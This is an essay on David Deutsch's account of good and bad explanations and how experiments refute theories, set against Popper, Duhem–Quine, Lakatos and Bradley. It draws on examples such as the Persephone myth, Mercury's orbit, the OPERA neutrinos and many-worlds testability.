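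## What counts as a flaw in an explanation

Deutsch expects even our best theories to be false, so he thinks anyone who wants better ones must look for flaws in those we have. A failed prediction is one sign of a flaw, but Deutsch thinks it is not the most common one. He lists three marks of a bad explanation without mentioning prediction.

### Three marks of a bad explanation

For Deutsch, an explanation is bad, or worse than a rival, to the extent that it has any of these marks:

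1. It does not seem to account for its explicandum.
2. It appears to clash with explanations that are good in other respects.
3. Someone could easily adapt it to account for anything at all.

One of his examples illustrates the first and third marks. A cook uses ordinary kitchen scales to divide dough into pieces of equal weight, and a laboratory balance later shows that the pieces match exactly. Kitchen scales have friction and play in their moving parts, so one would expect small differences. The theory of how the scales work does not explain the exact match, so it has the first mark. "It was a coincidence" is consistent with the match but has the third mark, because one could say the same about any set of weights.

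General relativity and quantum theory illustrate the second. They are inconsistent with each other, so each clashes with an explanation that is otherwise very good. Physicists keep both because nobody has a single theory that explains everything the two explain. The marks are therefore matters of degree, and having one is a reason to look for a better theory but not necessarily to drop the current one.

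The second mark defines bad explanations partly in terms of good ones, so it could be called circular, and the word "seem" does not specify to whom. In general, Deutsch holds that an explanation is better the more it is constrained by what it is meant to explain and by other good explanations.

### Bad explanations and false ones

A bad explanation can be true. A theory's truth depends only on the facts and does not change, but the quality of an explanation also depends on what else people know at the time, including rival theories and the results of past experiments. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions*, a forum post about Deutsch's ideas, gives the example of explaining a conjuring trick by saying that the conjurer did something. Popper, in *Science as Falsification*, similarly allowed that a pseudo-science can reach the truth by luck and that genuine science is often wrong.

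A good explanation can be less true than a bad one. In the third century BC, Aristarchus of Samos argued that the Earth goes round the sun. He was closer to the truth than most astronomers, who held that the Earth is at rest, but his theory clashed with the best account of motion then available, which implied that a moving Earth would leave falling bodies behind. His theory also implied that the stars should shift slightly during the year. Nobody could see this shift, so he had to suppose that the stars were enormously far away. He was right about the distance, but astronomers did not measure the shift until the 1830s. By then his theory had become a much better explanation, although it was no truer than before.

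Deutsch describes the possibility more strictly. The good explanation may make only some of the true assertions that the bad one makes, but all of the bad one's false assertions and more. This condition is hard to satisfy. Popper had tried to define closeness to the truth in the same way. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that, if a theory asserts everything that follows from it, his definition can never rank one false theory above another. Suppose that *B* (the bad explanation) and *G* (the good one) are both false, and that *B* is truer in this sense. Let *f* be a falsehood that *B* entails.

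- If *B* entails some truth *t* that *G* does not, then *B* also entails "*f* and *t*", which is false. *G* must entail all of *B*'s falsehoods, including this one, so *G* entails *t* after all.
- If *G* entails some falsehood *g* that *B* does not, then *G* also entails "if *f*, then *g*", which counts as true because *f* is false. *B* must entail all of *G*'s truths, including this one. Since *B* also entails *f*, it entails *g* after all.

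Deutsch's strict version therefore works only if the bad explanation is wholly true, or if one counts only the assertions someone chooses to list. Aristarchus's theory was surely not wholly true, so the comparison above relies on such a list. The distinction between bad and false still holds, however, because it depends only on the fact that knowledge changes while the truth of a given theory does not.

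### Persephone and the tilted Earth

Deutsch's main example of the third mark, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a Greek myth about the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnapped Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, negotiated her release. The contract required Persephone to marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. While Persephone is away, Demeter is sad and makes the world cold.

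Deutsch points out that this myth is an explanation, because it describes something that, if real, would bring winter about. It is also testable. If Demeter's sadness cools the world, winter must come everywhere at once, and an expedition to Australia would have refuted that. He thinks the myth's flaw is that its details have almost nothing to do with winter. He invents a variant in which Persephone escaped and returns every spring to take revenge by filling the caverns of the underworld with cool air. The hot air she displaces rises and causes summer. This variant fits the same observations, though its account of what happened is nearly the opposite. In the Norse version, the seasons follow the fortunes of Freyr, a god at war with the forces of cold. That explains unsettled weather rather better than the Greek myth does, but it is rather worse at explaining why the seasons are so regular.

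The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to the plane of its orbit, and keeps pointing in the same direction as the Earth goes round the sun. Each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. At noon in Athens, at 38 degrees north, the sun is 90 − 38 + 23.4 = 75.4 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 90 − 38 − 23.4 = 28.6 degrees at midwinter. Ignoring the atmosphere, the sunlight falling on each square metre of level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle. Since sin 75.4° is about 0.97 and sin 28.6° is about 0.48, the ground receives about twice as much sunlight at midsummer noon as at midwinter noon. Melbourne is almost as far south as Athens is north, so it receives roughly the lower amount in June and the higher amount in December.

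| Detail | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage contract | Yearly revenge | Winter still comes once a year |
| Magic seed | A spell or an oath | The same |
| Persephone and Demeter | Freyr | Nearly the same |
| The sun as the source of heat | The moon | Fails, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat yearly |
| An axis with a fixed direction | An axis that always leans towards the sun | One hemisphere has permanent summer |
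| A tilted axis | An upright axis | No seasons of this kind |

Deutsch calls an explanation *hard to vary* if changing its details would stop it from explaining what it is meant to explain. The parts of the tilt theory are also tied to other knowledge. We know from other cases that surfaces facing a heat source warm up more than slanted ones, and that the axis of a spinning body keeps its direction. But people do not usually chill their surroundings when they are sad, and nothing except the winter itself indicates that Demeter is sad.

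The difference matters most when a prediction fails. If the ancient Greeks had learned that the south has summer during their winter, they could have said that the warmth Demeter banishes from her neighbourhood goes there. They could have adapted the story just as easily to explain weekly seasons or green rainbows. If both hemispheres had winter at the same time, supporters of the tilt theory could not have adapted it in this way, because no small change makes a tilted axis produce that result.

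Being hard to vary does not make a theory true, though. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed that there are exactly six planets because there are exactly five regular solids, one for each gap between neighbouring planets' spheres. He could choose the order of the solids, but geometry does not allow a sixth. The theory was about as hard to vary as a theory can be, but it fitted the planets' distances only roughly, and it could not accommodate a seventh planet when Uranus was discovered in 1781. Being hard to vary made the theory's mistake easy to expose, which is all that Deutsch's argument requires.

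### Why most theories are never tested

Deutsch says that scientists reject the vast majority of theories consistent with the evidence simply because they are bad explanations, without testing them by experiment. His example in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. This theory is testable, but nobody tests it because it doesn't explain how grass could cure a cold. There is a similar theory for every other plant and every other quantity, and nobody could test them all.

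One can also produce such theories by altering good ones. Suppose an ancient astronomer dislikes what the tilt theory implies about distant countries. He proposes that seasons in the known world come when the theory predicts, and that everywhere else they come at those same times. This agrees with everything he has observed and is as testable as the original. But a tilted axis cannot cause the same seasons in both hemispheres at once. By denying the tilt's effects abroad, he has also denied that it causes the seasons at home. He can tell without travelling that his theory now predicts when the seasons come but doesn't explain why.

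The policy of testing nothing without a good explanation can exclude useful remedies, because some work before anyone can explain them. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different treatments to pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered best. Lind blamed the disease on blocked perspiration, and nobody knew about vitamin C. The policy would apparently have ruled out his useful trial. Deutsch could reply that Lind did not pick citrus fruit at random. Earlier sailors had reported that it helped, and their reports needed explaining, whereas nobody reports that grass cures colds. This reply is fair, but it loosens the rule, because it implies that a theory may be worth testing when there is something to explain, even if nobody yet has a good explanation of it.

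### Popper's standards and the ban on ad hoc rescue

Popper himself judges a theory by its *content*, or how much it rules out, and by how severely people can test it. Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, quotes Popper's highest rule, that scientists must design their procedures so as not to protect any statement from falsification. The rule matters because people can usually save a theory from an awkward result by adding an assumption. An assumption is *ad hoc* if someone adds it only for this purpose and it has no other testable consequences.

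Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory from a failed prediction by adding an auxiliary hypothesis. Maher's lecture slides, *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, quote his rule that the new hypothesis must increase the testability of the whole system. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory implied, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier had calculated the planet would be and found Neptune within about a degree of that place. Mayer (2012) notes that the hypothesis was more than an excuse for the failed prediction, because one can look for a planet whether or not Newton's laws are true. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, closer to the sun, to explain why Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted one. Popper's rule allowed this rescue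 too, but the planet does not exist, and Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

Popper's rule works less well against myths. A Greek who says that Demeter sends the warmth south can add a new testable consequence, that the warmth crosses the equator each autumn and travellers there should feel a hot wind. When nobody feels the wind, the Greek can say that the warmth travels underground and heats the wells. Each patch adds to what the story rules out and so satisfies the rule as it stands, but nobody learns anything about the seasons. Requiring higher content does not help either, because one can make the myth bolder by giving the exact hour at which Demeter starts to grieve. By Deutsch's third mark, every version of the myth is flawed. Deutsch also has his own version of the ban on rescues. Anyone who claims that an apparent flaw is unreal must propose a theory of why it is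 unreal, and others then judge that theory as an explanation.

Popper saw that testability was not enough. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he also required a new theory to start from a simple and powerful idea that connects things nobody had connected before, and to pass some of its new tests. The first requirement would exclude the patched myth, but Popper admitted that it was rather vague, so on this point he was no more exact than Deutsch.

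Maxwell reviews other critics' objections to Popper's rules. For example, Popper wanted a new theory to have more content than its predecessor, but scientists may do well to pursue one that has less at first, if it solves a problem the old theory could not solve. They may also do well to work for a time with an inconsistent theory, hoping to repair it. Maxwell thinks such cases show only that long-term rules need short-term exceptions, as in war or chess. Deutsch's marks need no exceptions for these cases, because a mark makes a theory worse in one respect but does not forbid anyone to work on it.

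Maxwell's own, deeper objection is that Popper gave no reason to think his rules serve the aims of science better than other rules would. Maxwell suggests making the search for explanations a fundamental aim. Deutsch does so, and he can give a reason for the third mark. If people can adapt a theory to any result, a failed test only leads them to another version of it, so their experiments don't correct anything.

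### Whether "hard to vary" is simplicity under another name

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should not assume more than necessary. A commenter on the forum post about Deutsch argues that a hard-to-vary explanation is just one with no redundant parts, and that Deutsch has therefore restated the razor in a more subjective form. Deutsch rejects the razor, since "Demeter did it" is about as simple as an explanation can be but is extremely easy to vary.

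The commenter is partly right. Anyone can make endless variants of the tilt theory, all with the same predictions, by adding goddesses who watch the Earth turn and do nothing. Deutsch can call the theory hard to vary only if he disregards additions that explain nothing, and this is a demand for simplicity. But he demands more than simplicity. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* quotes the physicist Frank Wilczek on a case where removing parts would ruin a theory. The theory of the force that holds quarks together contains eight kinds of gluon, which looks extravagant, but if one removes a gluon or changes its properties, the theory starts to imply probabilities below zero or above one.

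Counting adjustable constants is another way to measure simplicity, and it comes closer to what Deutsch means. Popper himself treated simplicity as a kind of falsifiability. Three points fix a circle, so a fourth can contradict the claim that an orbit is circular. It generally takes five points to fix an ellipse and a sixth to contradict it. The circle is simpler, and this means that it is easier to refute. However, the number of constants is not always a guide. The formula

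*y* = sin(*ωx*)

has only one, *ω*. Yet unless the chosen values of *x* are related by whole-number equations, some value of *ω* brings the curve as close as one likes to any list of *y*-values between −1 and 1. No finite set of such measurements, each with a margin of error, could refute the claim that some curve of this form fits them. A formula with one constant can therefore be easier to vary than one with five.

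### Adjustable constants and attempts at measurement

Elton (2020) notes in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* that the tilt theory also has an adjustable constant, the angle of tilt. If the Greeks had measured a different angle, they would have put a different number into the theory. This would be a serious flaw if they could choose a new number for each observation, but one measurement fixes it. In Athens the noon sun is 46.8 degrees higher at midsummer than at midwinter, and the tilt is half of that, 23.4 degrees. The same tilt implies that the sun stays up all night at midsummer north of about 66.6 degrees latitude, and that it passes directly overhead only within 23.4 degrees of the equator. Observations at other latitudes can therefore show that the theory is wrong.

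Ancient astronomers who modelled each planet's path as a combination of circles were in a weaker position. They could approximate any repeating path by using enough circles of suitable sizes and speeds. So a theory with adjustable constants fails Deutsch's test only if people can keep readjusting them, or adding more, to fit whatever they find. A constant whose value nobody can explain leaves a question for a deeper theory, but it doesn't necessarily spoil the explanation it appears in.

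Elton tries to make "hard to vary" measurable, with machine learning in mind. He points out that one has to limit which variants count, because enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. He distinguishes two quantities. *Internal variability* is how much a theory can change without changing its predictions. One might measure it by the size of the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that fit the data equally well, but Elton knows of no easy way to compute that size for large models. *External variability* is how much a theory has to change to fit new data. It would be the length of the shortest computer program that turns the old model into one that fits. No general method can compute this length, although one can approximate it. The length would also depend on the new data chosen, so Elton suggests counting only data that physical processes could produce.

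Both measures treat a theory as a rule that turns inputs into predictions. Elton does this deliberately to avoid the debate about what an explanation is. But it leaves out what Deutsch objected to in the Persephone myth. The story of her contract and the story of her revenge yield the same prediction, so they are the same prediction rule. Counting them as two variants requires a way to count different claims about what exists, which neither measure provides.

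### Whether the rules can stay imprecise

Deutsch does not think he needs a measure. A method meant to give theories authority, by showing that they are probable or that we ought to believe them, would need exact rules. Otherwise, two scientists who read the rules differently could draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment, and the conclusions could not both have authority. Deutsch claims no authority for his rules, which are meant only to help people find mistakes. Two scientists who disagree about whether a theory is flawed will pursue different research, and one may find something that counts as a flaw by both their standards. He adds that nobody can define explanation once and for all, because people invent new kinds. Darwin, for example, explained the origin of species without predicting future species from past ones.

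This is a good answer to anyone who wants a procedure for certifying theories. It also fits how people handle other vague standards. Jurors, for example, have no exact definition of reasonable doubt. Deutsch thinks they should convict when every explanation they can think of that clears the defendant is bad, and they can argue case by case about whether those explanations are bad.

The answer is less convincing when people disagree about a verdict. Deutsch uses the marks to conclude, for example, that no theory containing truly random events can be a fundamental description of nature. A physicist who thinks that such theories explain well enough can accept all three marks and reject the conclusion. Deutsch has a reply to people who reinterpret the criteria with hindsight to get the result they want, which is that their reading is itself easy to vary and so has the third mark. But the physicist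 may have read the criteria the same way all along. In that case the marks do not settle the dispute, though they do show that the two sides should argue about whether randomness leaves something unexplained.

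## How an experiment refutes a theory

A black swan contradicts "All swans are white" without any other assumption. Few scientific theories can be tested so directly. Newton's theory of gravity, taken alone, implies nothing about where Uranus will be tonight. To get a prediction, an astronomer also has to make assumptions about the masses and positions of the other planets and how the telescope works, and assume that no unknown body is pulling on Uranus.

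Let *T* be the theory under test, *B* the *background knowledge* that the test relies on, and *P* the prediction. When the prediction fails, the argument runs:

1. *T* ∧ *B* entails *P*.
2. *P* is false.
3. Therefore *T* ∧ *B* is false.

The conclusion is equivalent to ¬*T* ∨ ¬*B*, which means that at least one of *T* and *B* is false, but the astronomer cannot determine which by logic alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general, so philosophers call it the *Duhem–Quine thesis*.

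Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, accepted that a false prediction refutes the whole system of theories and initial conditions used to deduce it, and no single statement in particular. The only statements not implicated are those the prediction does not depend on. Popper thought that investigators have to guess which of the others to change, and that they should not spare the ones that look harmless. Before Einstein, for example, hardly anyone would have thought of questioning the assumption that if two distant events are simultaneous for one observer, they are simultaneous for all.

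### Neptune and Mercury

Two cases from nineteenth-century astronomy had the same logical form but opposite outcomes. In the case of Uranus, the false statement was in *B*, because astronomers had left out Neptune's gravity.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the sun slowly moves round. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this motion, but not for about 43 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier blamed *B* here too, but this time *T* was false. According to Einstein's theory of 1915, the closest point advances in each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

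Δ*φ* = 6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

where *M* is the mass of the sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the ellipse and *e* a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.104 seconds of arc. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 seconds of arc. Astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in the formula for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

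In 1860 nobody could have told these cases apart by logic, because in both a prediction from *T* ∧ *B* had failed and an unseen planet would have explained the failure. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa 2025) concludes from the same two cases that scientists eliminate a theory only by comparing it with its rivals.

Physicists now face a similar choice about galaxies. The outer parts of spiral galaxies rotate faster than the standard theory of gravity implies, given the visible matter. Most physicists change *B* and suppose that there is unseen "dark" matter, which on the standard model makes up about 85% of all matter. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing *T* instead, so that gravity departs from Newton's law at accelerations below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. His proposal, known as MOND, predicts the rotation of individual galaxies very well, and nobody has detected dark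 matter except through its gravity. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, nevertheless argue that MOND fails by Popper's standards, because it conflicts with observations that general relativity explains, such as the bending of light. The astrophysicist David Merritt has defended MOND by the same standards. So people who agree about Popper's method can still disagree about which statement to give up when a prediction fails.

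### Popper's rules for a failed prediction

Popper thought that rules of method had to do what logic could not. In the chapter *Falsifiability* of his 1959 book, he lists four ways to save any theory from any result. Its defenders can add an ad hoc hypothesis, change the definitions of its terms, doubt the experimenter, or doubt that the theorist has drawn the right consequences. He conceded that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether its supporters will do these things. Whether a theory is open to refutation therefore depends partly on how people treat it. Besides requiring that an auxiliary hypothesis make the whole system more testable, he gave them these rules:

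- If they change a definition, they must test the system again as if it were new.
- If other people can repeat an experiment, they must accept its result or answer it with a counter-experiment.
- They should ignore stray observations. A theory counts as falsified only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it.

Under the last rule, a few reports that conflict with a theory are not enough to refute it. Someone must also propose a low-level hypothesis that describes the effect, and this *falsifying hypothesis* must itself pass tests. A single sighting of a black swan might be a mistake, but anyone can go to a certain river and check the hypothesis that black swans breed there.

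Popper's example of a bad way to rescue a theory involves the ether, the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this suggestion had no falsifiable consequences. He later admitted that it had some, though fewer than Einstein's theory of relativity, which makes the difference between the two one of degree.

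These rules help investigators decide whether *P* is false, but they help less in deciding whether to reject *T* or *B*. The extra motion of Mercury's orbit was a reproducible effect, and by the 1880s astronomers had measured it well, so by the last rule *T* ∧ *B* had failed. But the rule on auxiliary hypotheses allowed Le Verrier to keep *T* and add a planet.

### Kuhn, Lakatos and the theories that scientists keep

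Astronomers went on using Newton's theory for more than fifty years after Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit did not fit it. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in 1962 that scientists normally behave this way. He said they treat a failed prediction as a puzzle to solve within the accepted theory, and give up the theory only when they have another to replace it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Imre Lakatos, who taught with Popper in London, disputed Popper's description of the search for Neptune as a severe test that Newton's theory passed. Lakatos asked what astronomers would have done if Galle had found nothing. They would surely not have abandoned Newton's theory. They could have blamed the atmosphere for disturbing the telescope, or supposed that a belt of asteroids was hiding the planet. If failing to find the planet would not have counted against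 the theory, it is hard to see how the search put the theory at risk.

Lakatos concluded that scientists protect the core of a theory by revising auxiliary hypotheses when predictions fail. He proposed judging the whole series of revisions. A *research programme* is progressive while its revisions lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating when they only explain away failures.

Hilary Putnam added a logical reason why scientists are reluctant to blame the theory. Popper usually wrote as if a prediction needed only the theory and some statements about particular circumstances, which scientists can check individually. But an astronomer predicting an orbit also assumes that no other body is near enough to matter. That assumption is a general statement about everything nearby, and it is often easier to doubt than the theory.

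This criticism correctly describes what scientists do, and Popper agreed with much of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he did not expect a scientist to abandon a falsified theory before finding a better one. Duerr and Wolf add that for Popper every falsification is itself a guess about where the error lies. This makes his position more realistic, but it weakens the meaning of "falsified", because a scientist can call a theory falsified, go on using it, and turn out to have been wrong about the falsification.

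### Problematic theories and refuted ones

Deutsch accepts the Duhem–Quine thesis and avoids much of this trouble by separating two things that Popper called by one name. A theory is *problematic* if someone has found an apparent flaw in it or an apparent conflict with something else. It is *refuted* if it is not a good explanation and has a rival that is a good explanation of at least the same things. A failed prediction by itself can only make a theory problematic.

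On these definitions, Mercury's orbit made Newton's theory problematic in the nineteenth century, and Einstein's explanation refuted it in 1915. Astronomers who kept Newton's theory until then broke no rule, because they had no better explanation. They could not have solved the problem by asserting ¬*T*, since denying an explanation does not explain anything.

According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, there are countless consistent ways to revise *T* ∧ *B*. Deutsch thinks this matters little in practice, because few of them are good explanations. Scientists usually know of at most one good explanation of a thing, and he says things are going very well when they know of two. They can then carry out a *crucial test*, an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Ideally, every possible result would make all but one of the competing theories problematic.

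Popper held that successful tests do not support a theory because a prediction can be true when the theory is false. Deutsch's definitions also give him a different reason. He treats a test result as one more thing to explain. A theory that explains the result gains no new flaw, but it keeps any flaws it already had. A successful prediction can help a theory only indirectly, by creating a problem for a rival theory.

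Deutsch's definition of "refuted" conflicts with ordinary usage. Astronomers looked for Le Verrier's planet near the sun and could not confirm that it was there. Most people would say that they refuted his hypothesis. But nobody had a good rival explanation of Mercury's orbit until 1915, so on Deutsch's definition the hypothesis was at most problematic until then. Deutsch could consistently reply that astronomers were free to drop it as a bad explanation without calling it refuted. But "refuted" would then no longer cover one of the plainest ways of finding out that something is not so.

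Deutsch's definition also makes refutation depend on which rival theories people have thought of. Newton's theory was as false in 1700 as in 1915, but nobody could have refuted it until somebody proposed a rival. Deutsch accepts this because he treats every refutation as tentative. Lakatos objected that Popper's kind of falsification could lead scientists to reject a true theory and accept a false one. The same can happen under Deutsch's rules, and he claims only that further criticism may correct the mistake.

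### The neutrinos that seemed too fast

Deutsch's example is the OPERA experiment. Physicists at CERN, near Geneva, sent neutrinos through the Earth's crust to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are particles so light that at these energies they should travel at almost exactly the speed of light. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that they had travelled faster. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam"* (2011), a commentary from the following month, gives the reported excess as 7.4 kilometres per second, about 25 millionths of the speed of light. Light covers the distance in 2.4 milliseconds, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) early.

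The team could not time each neutrino's flight directly, because CERN produced the neutrinos with bursts of protons lasting 10.5 microseconds, and any proton in a burst might have produced a given neutrino. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011; final version 2012) therefore compared the timing of the bursts with the timing of 15,223 detections. The comparison relied on satellite receivers, atomic clocks, a survey of the distance to within 20 centimetres, and estimates of the delay in each cable and circuit, all of which belonged to *B*.

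After correcting for faults in the instruments, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8. This result is consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. Deutsch attributes the original result to a badly attached optical cable.

Reproducing the effect, as Popper demanded, would not have been enough to expose the fault. Late in 2011 the team timed individual neutrinos from much shorter bursts and at first found the same early arrival, because the signals still passed through the faulty equipment. An independent check required a different apparatus. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed neutrinos from the same beam with another detector in the same laboratory and found no early arrival.

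In Deutsch's terms, the first result made both relativity and the background knowledge about the equipment problematic. It refuted neither, because at first nobody had a good explanation of the 60 nanoseconds. "Something must be wrong with the apparatus" was a bad explanation, since anyone can say that about any unwelcome result. The delay caused by the cable was a much better one, because the team could measure it and check whether it had the right size and direction.

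New laws of physics would have had to fit much other evidence. In 1987 astronomers detected neutrinos from an exploding star, and their arrival times implied that their speed was within 2 parts in a billion of the speed of light. The excess that OPERA first reported was over ten thousand times that limit. The star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so a new law could have made the excess depend on energy, but physicists would have had to explain that dependence.

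### Refuting a theory that predicted nothing false

If refutation depends on explanations, an experiment might refute a theory without contradicting any of its predictions, and Deutsch argues that this can happen. Suppose that *D* and *E* are both good explanations of everything known so far, and that the only problem with either is that the other exists. Suppose also that a proposed experiment has possible results *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on. *D* predicts *a*₁. According to *E*, every possible result happens, each seen by a different copy of the observer.

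1. Suppose that the observer sees *a*₂. *D* has made a false prediction, so *D* and its background knowledge become problematic. *E* no longer has a good rival, and the observer tentatively regards *D* as refuted.
2. Suppose instead that the observer sees *a*₁. Both theories allow this. But there is now something new to explain, namely why the observer saw *a*₁ and not one of the others. *D* explains it and *E* does not, so *E* has a problem.
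3. The observer repeats the experiment many times and sees *a*₁ every time. This is a regularity that *D* explains and *E* leaves unexplained. If experimental error is not a good explanation either, *E* is refuted.

A defender of *E* can say that the run of *a*₁ was a coincidence. Deutsch replies that one could say this about any results, which is the third of his marks of a bad explanation. The defender would do better to find another theory *G* that explains why this experiment always gives *a*₁ although others do not, and defend *E* and *G* together. Deutsch notes that if nobody had thought of *D*, a result of *a*₁ would not have made *E* problematic, and nobody would have had a reason to do the experiment.

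He says that the argument works equally well if *E* implies only that *some* possible result happens. For example, a sealed machine has a button and ten lamps. One theory is that a wire connects the button to lamp 1. The other is only that the button can light any of the lamps. If lamp 1 lights on each of fifty presses, few people would keep the second theory, even though nothing has contradicted it.

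To describe what happens to *E*, Deutsch needs a notion of expectation that does not involve probability. He calls a result *x* *expected* under a theory if the theory would become problematic, or more problematic, if the experiment gave a different result. In this sense, someone who knows both theories expects, under *E*, not to see a long run of *a*₁, because such a run would make *E* problematic. Yet according to *E*, the run will certainly happen to one of the copies. Deutsch sees no contradiction, because whether a result is expected depends on which explanations people have, not on whether it will in fact happen.

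In Everettian, or many-worlds, quantum theory, every possible result of a measurement happens, and different instances of the observer see different results. Critics such as the physicist Adrian Kent have argued that no observation could count against such a theory. Deutsch answers that even *E* can be refuted, and that Everettian theory is far more testable than *E* because it also implies how a rational person would bet on the results.

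### Bradley's charge of circularity

The philosopher Darren Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, finds a gap at the second step. According to *E*, all the possible results will be observed, so *a*₁ will be observed. Why, then, does *E* not account for *a*₁? Bradley looks for the answer in Deutsch's definitions and reconstructs the reasoning like this:

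- Under *E*, *a*₁ is expected not to happen, because it would raise a problem for *E*.
- It would raise a problem for *E*, because *E* would be a bad explanation of it.
- *E* would be a bad explanation of it, because *E* seems not to account for it.

The chain of reasoning was meant to explain why *E* fails to account for *a*₁, but it ends by just asserting that *E* fails to. Bradley thinks that a long run of *a*₁ makes Deutsch's conclusion feel more natural without helping the argument, because according to *E* the run will happen too. He also finds it unclear what anyone should expect to see if *E* is true. There is one observer before the experiment and many afterwards, who see different things, so our usual ways of answering "What will I see?" don't work.

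He also doubts, more generally, that Popper's methods could solve a problem that Bayesian methods can't, because he thinks Bayesian methods can do whatever Popper's can.

Deutsch's paper contains more of an answer than Bradley allows. The second step calls for an explanation of why the observer saw *a*₁ *but not the others*, not simply of why *a*₁ happened. In the ten-lamp example, a theory on which the button can light any lamp implies that lamp 1 might light, but it does not explain why the other nine never do. The charge of circularity therefore fails for the version of *E* on which only one result happens.

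The reply is weaker for the version on which all the results happen. That version implies that other copies of the observer saw the other results, so the only fact left that might need explaining is that this observer saw *a*₁ each time. A defender of *E* can say that this needs no explanation, because somebody had to be the copy who saw that run, just as somebody has to be the person born in a given bed on a given night.

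Deutsch's third mark helps his case here. Bradley sets it aside as unnecessary to the discussion, although Deutsch says his argument depends on it. "Every result happens, so this one does" would fit any record an observer could have, so it is no better than "It was a coincidence". *D* fits only the record the observer actually has, which gives a reason for preferring it that is not circular.

Even so, it assumes that a theory should explain an observer's own record, not merely imply that such a record exists somewhere. This requirement is reasonable, since observers have no other records to test theories with. But someone who believed *E* could reject it, and Deutsch's definitions do not show that they would be wrong.

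If *E* is true, the copy who sees the long run of *a*₁ will wrongly reject *E* by following Deutsch's method. Deutsch accepts such results. He says that under Everettian theory, testing will refute different theories in different universes, and that this is not a defect because the method was never guaranteed to find the truth.

### Theories that assign probabilities

Many theories in physics attach a probability to each possible result, which Popper saw as a serious difficulty for his view. Suppose someone conjectures that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and it then lands heads 100 times in a row. The conjecture gives this run a probability of (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Because that is not zero, the run does not contradict the conjecture, and neither could any other finite series of tosses. Statements of probability are therefore unfalsifiable by Popper's own standard,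 and he admitted that their success in physics looked like a "fatal blow" to his ideas.

Popper showed that if scientists used such statements without restriction, they could "explain" any regularity as chance. They could explain gravity, for example, by supposing that particles really move at random and that, in a long enough history of the universe, there will be a period in which they all happen to move as if they attracted one another. He therefore proposed a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. In practice, they treat extremely improbable results as if the theory had ruled them out.

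Popper argued that when the number of events is large, it hardly matters how improbable a result has to be before we neglect it. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads must lie within about 0.0016 of 1/2 if we neglect deviations with a probability below one in a thousand, and within about 0.0036 if we neglect only those below one in a million million. Making the standard a billion times stricter only about doubles the range. With 10²⁰ events, roughly the number of molecules in a few cubic centimetres of air, both ranges are far too narrow for any instrument to detect.

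Deutsch's more general form of the rule is that scientists should deem a problem to exist if some statistical test shows that the observed frequencies of the results differ significantly from the probabilities. They have to choose the test without looking at the results, because every finite series of results fails some test.

Suppose that one theory gives *a*₁ a probability of 1/2, another gives it 2/3, and *a*₁ occurs 660 times in 1,000 trials. Under the first theory, the average number of occurrences would be 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 660 is about ten standard deviations away. Under the second, the average would be 667, and 660 is within half a standard deviation of it. Under the rule, the experimenter should treat the first theory as refuted.

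Deutsch thinks that this is not a real test. He argues that statements about probabilities imply only other statements about probabilities, never what happens. A probability of 1/2 does not imply that half the results will be *a*₁, or nearly half. It implies only that a proportion near a half is very probable. Infinite series of trials would not help, because nobody ever carries one out. So only the rule connects the theory with observation, and the rule is about how experimenters should behave, not about anything in nature.

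He then argues that if the theory leaves the results unexplained, it is already problematic without the rule, and if it explains them, calling it problematic does not make it so. He concludes that no theory with truly random events can be a fundamental explanation of nature, though such theories can be useful approximations. For example, we can treat dice as random because we can explain why nobody's hand is steady enough to control how they land.

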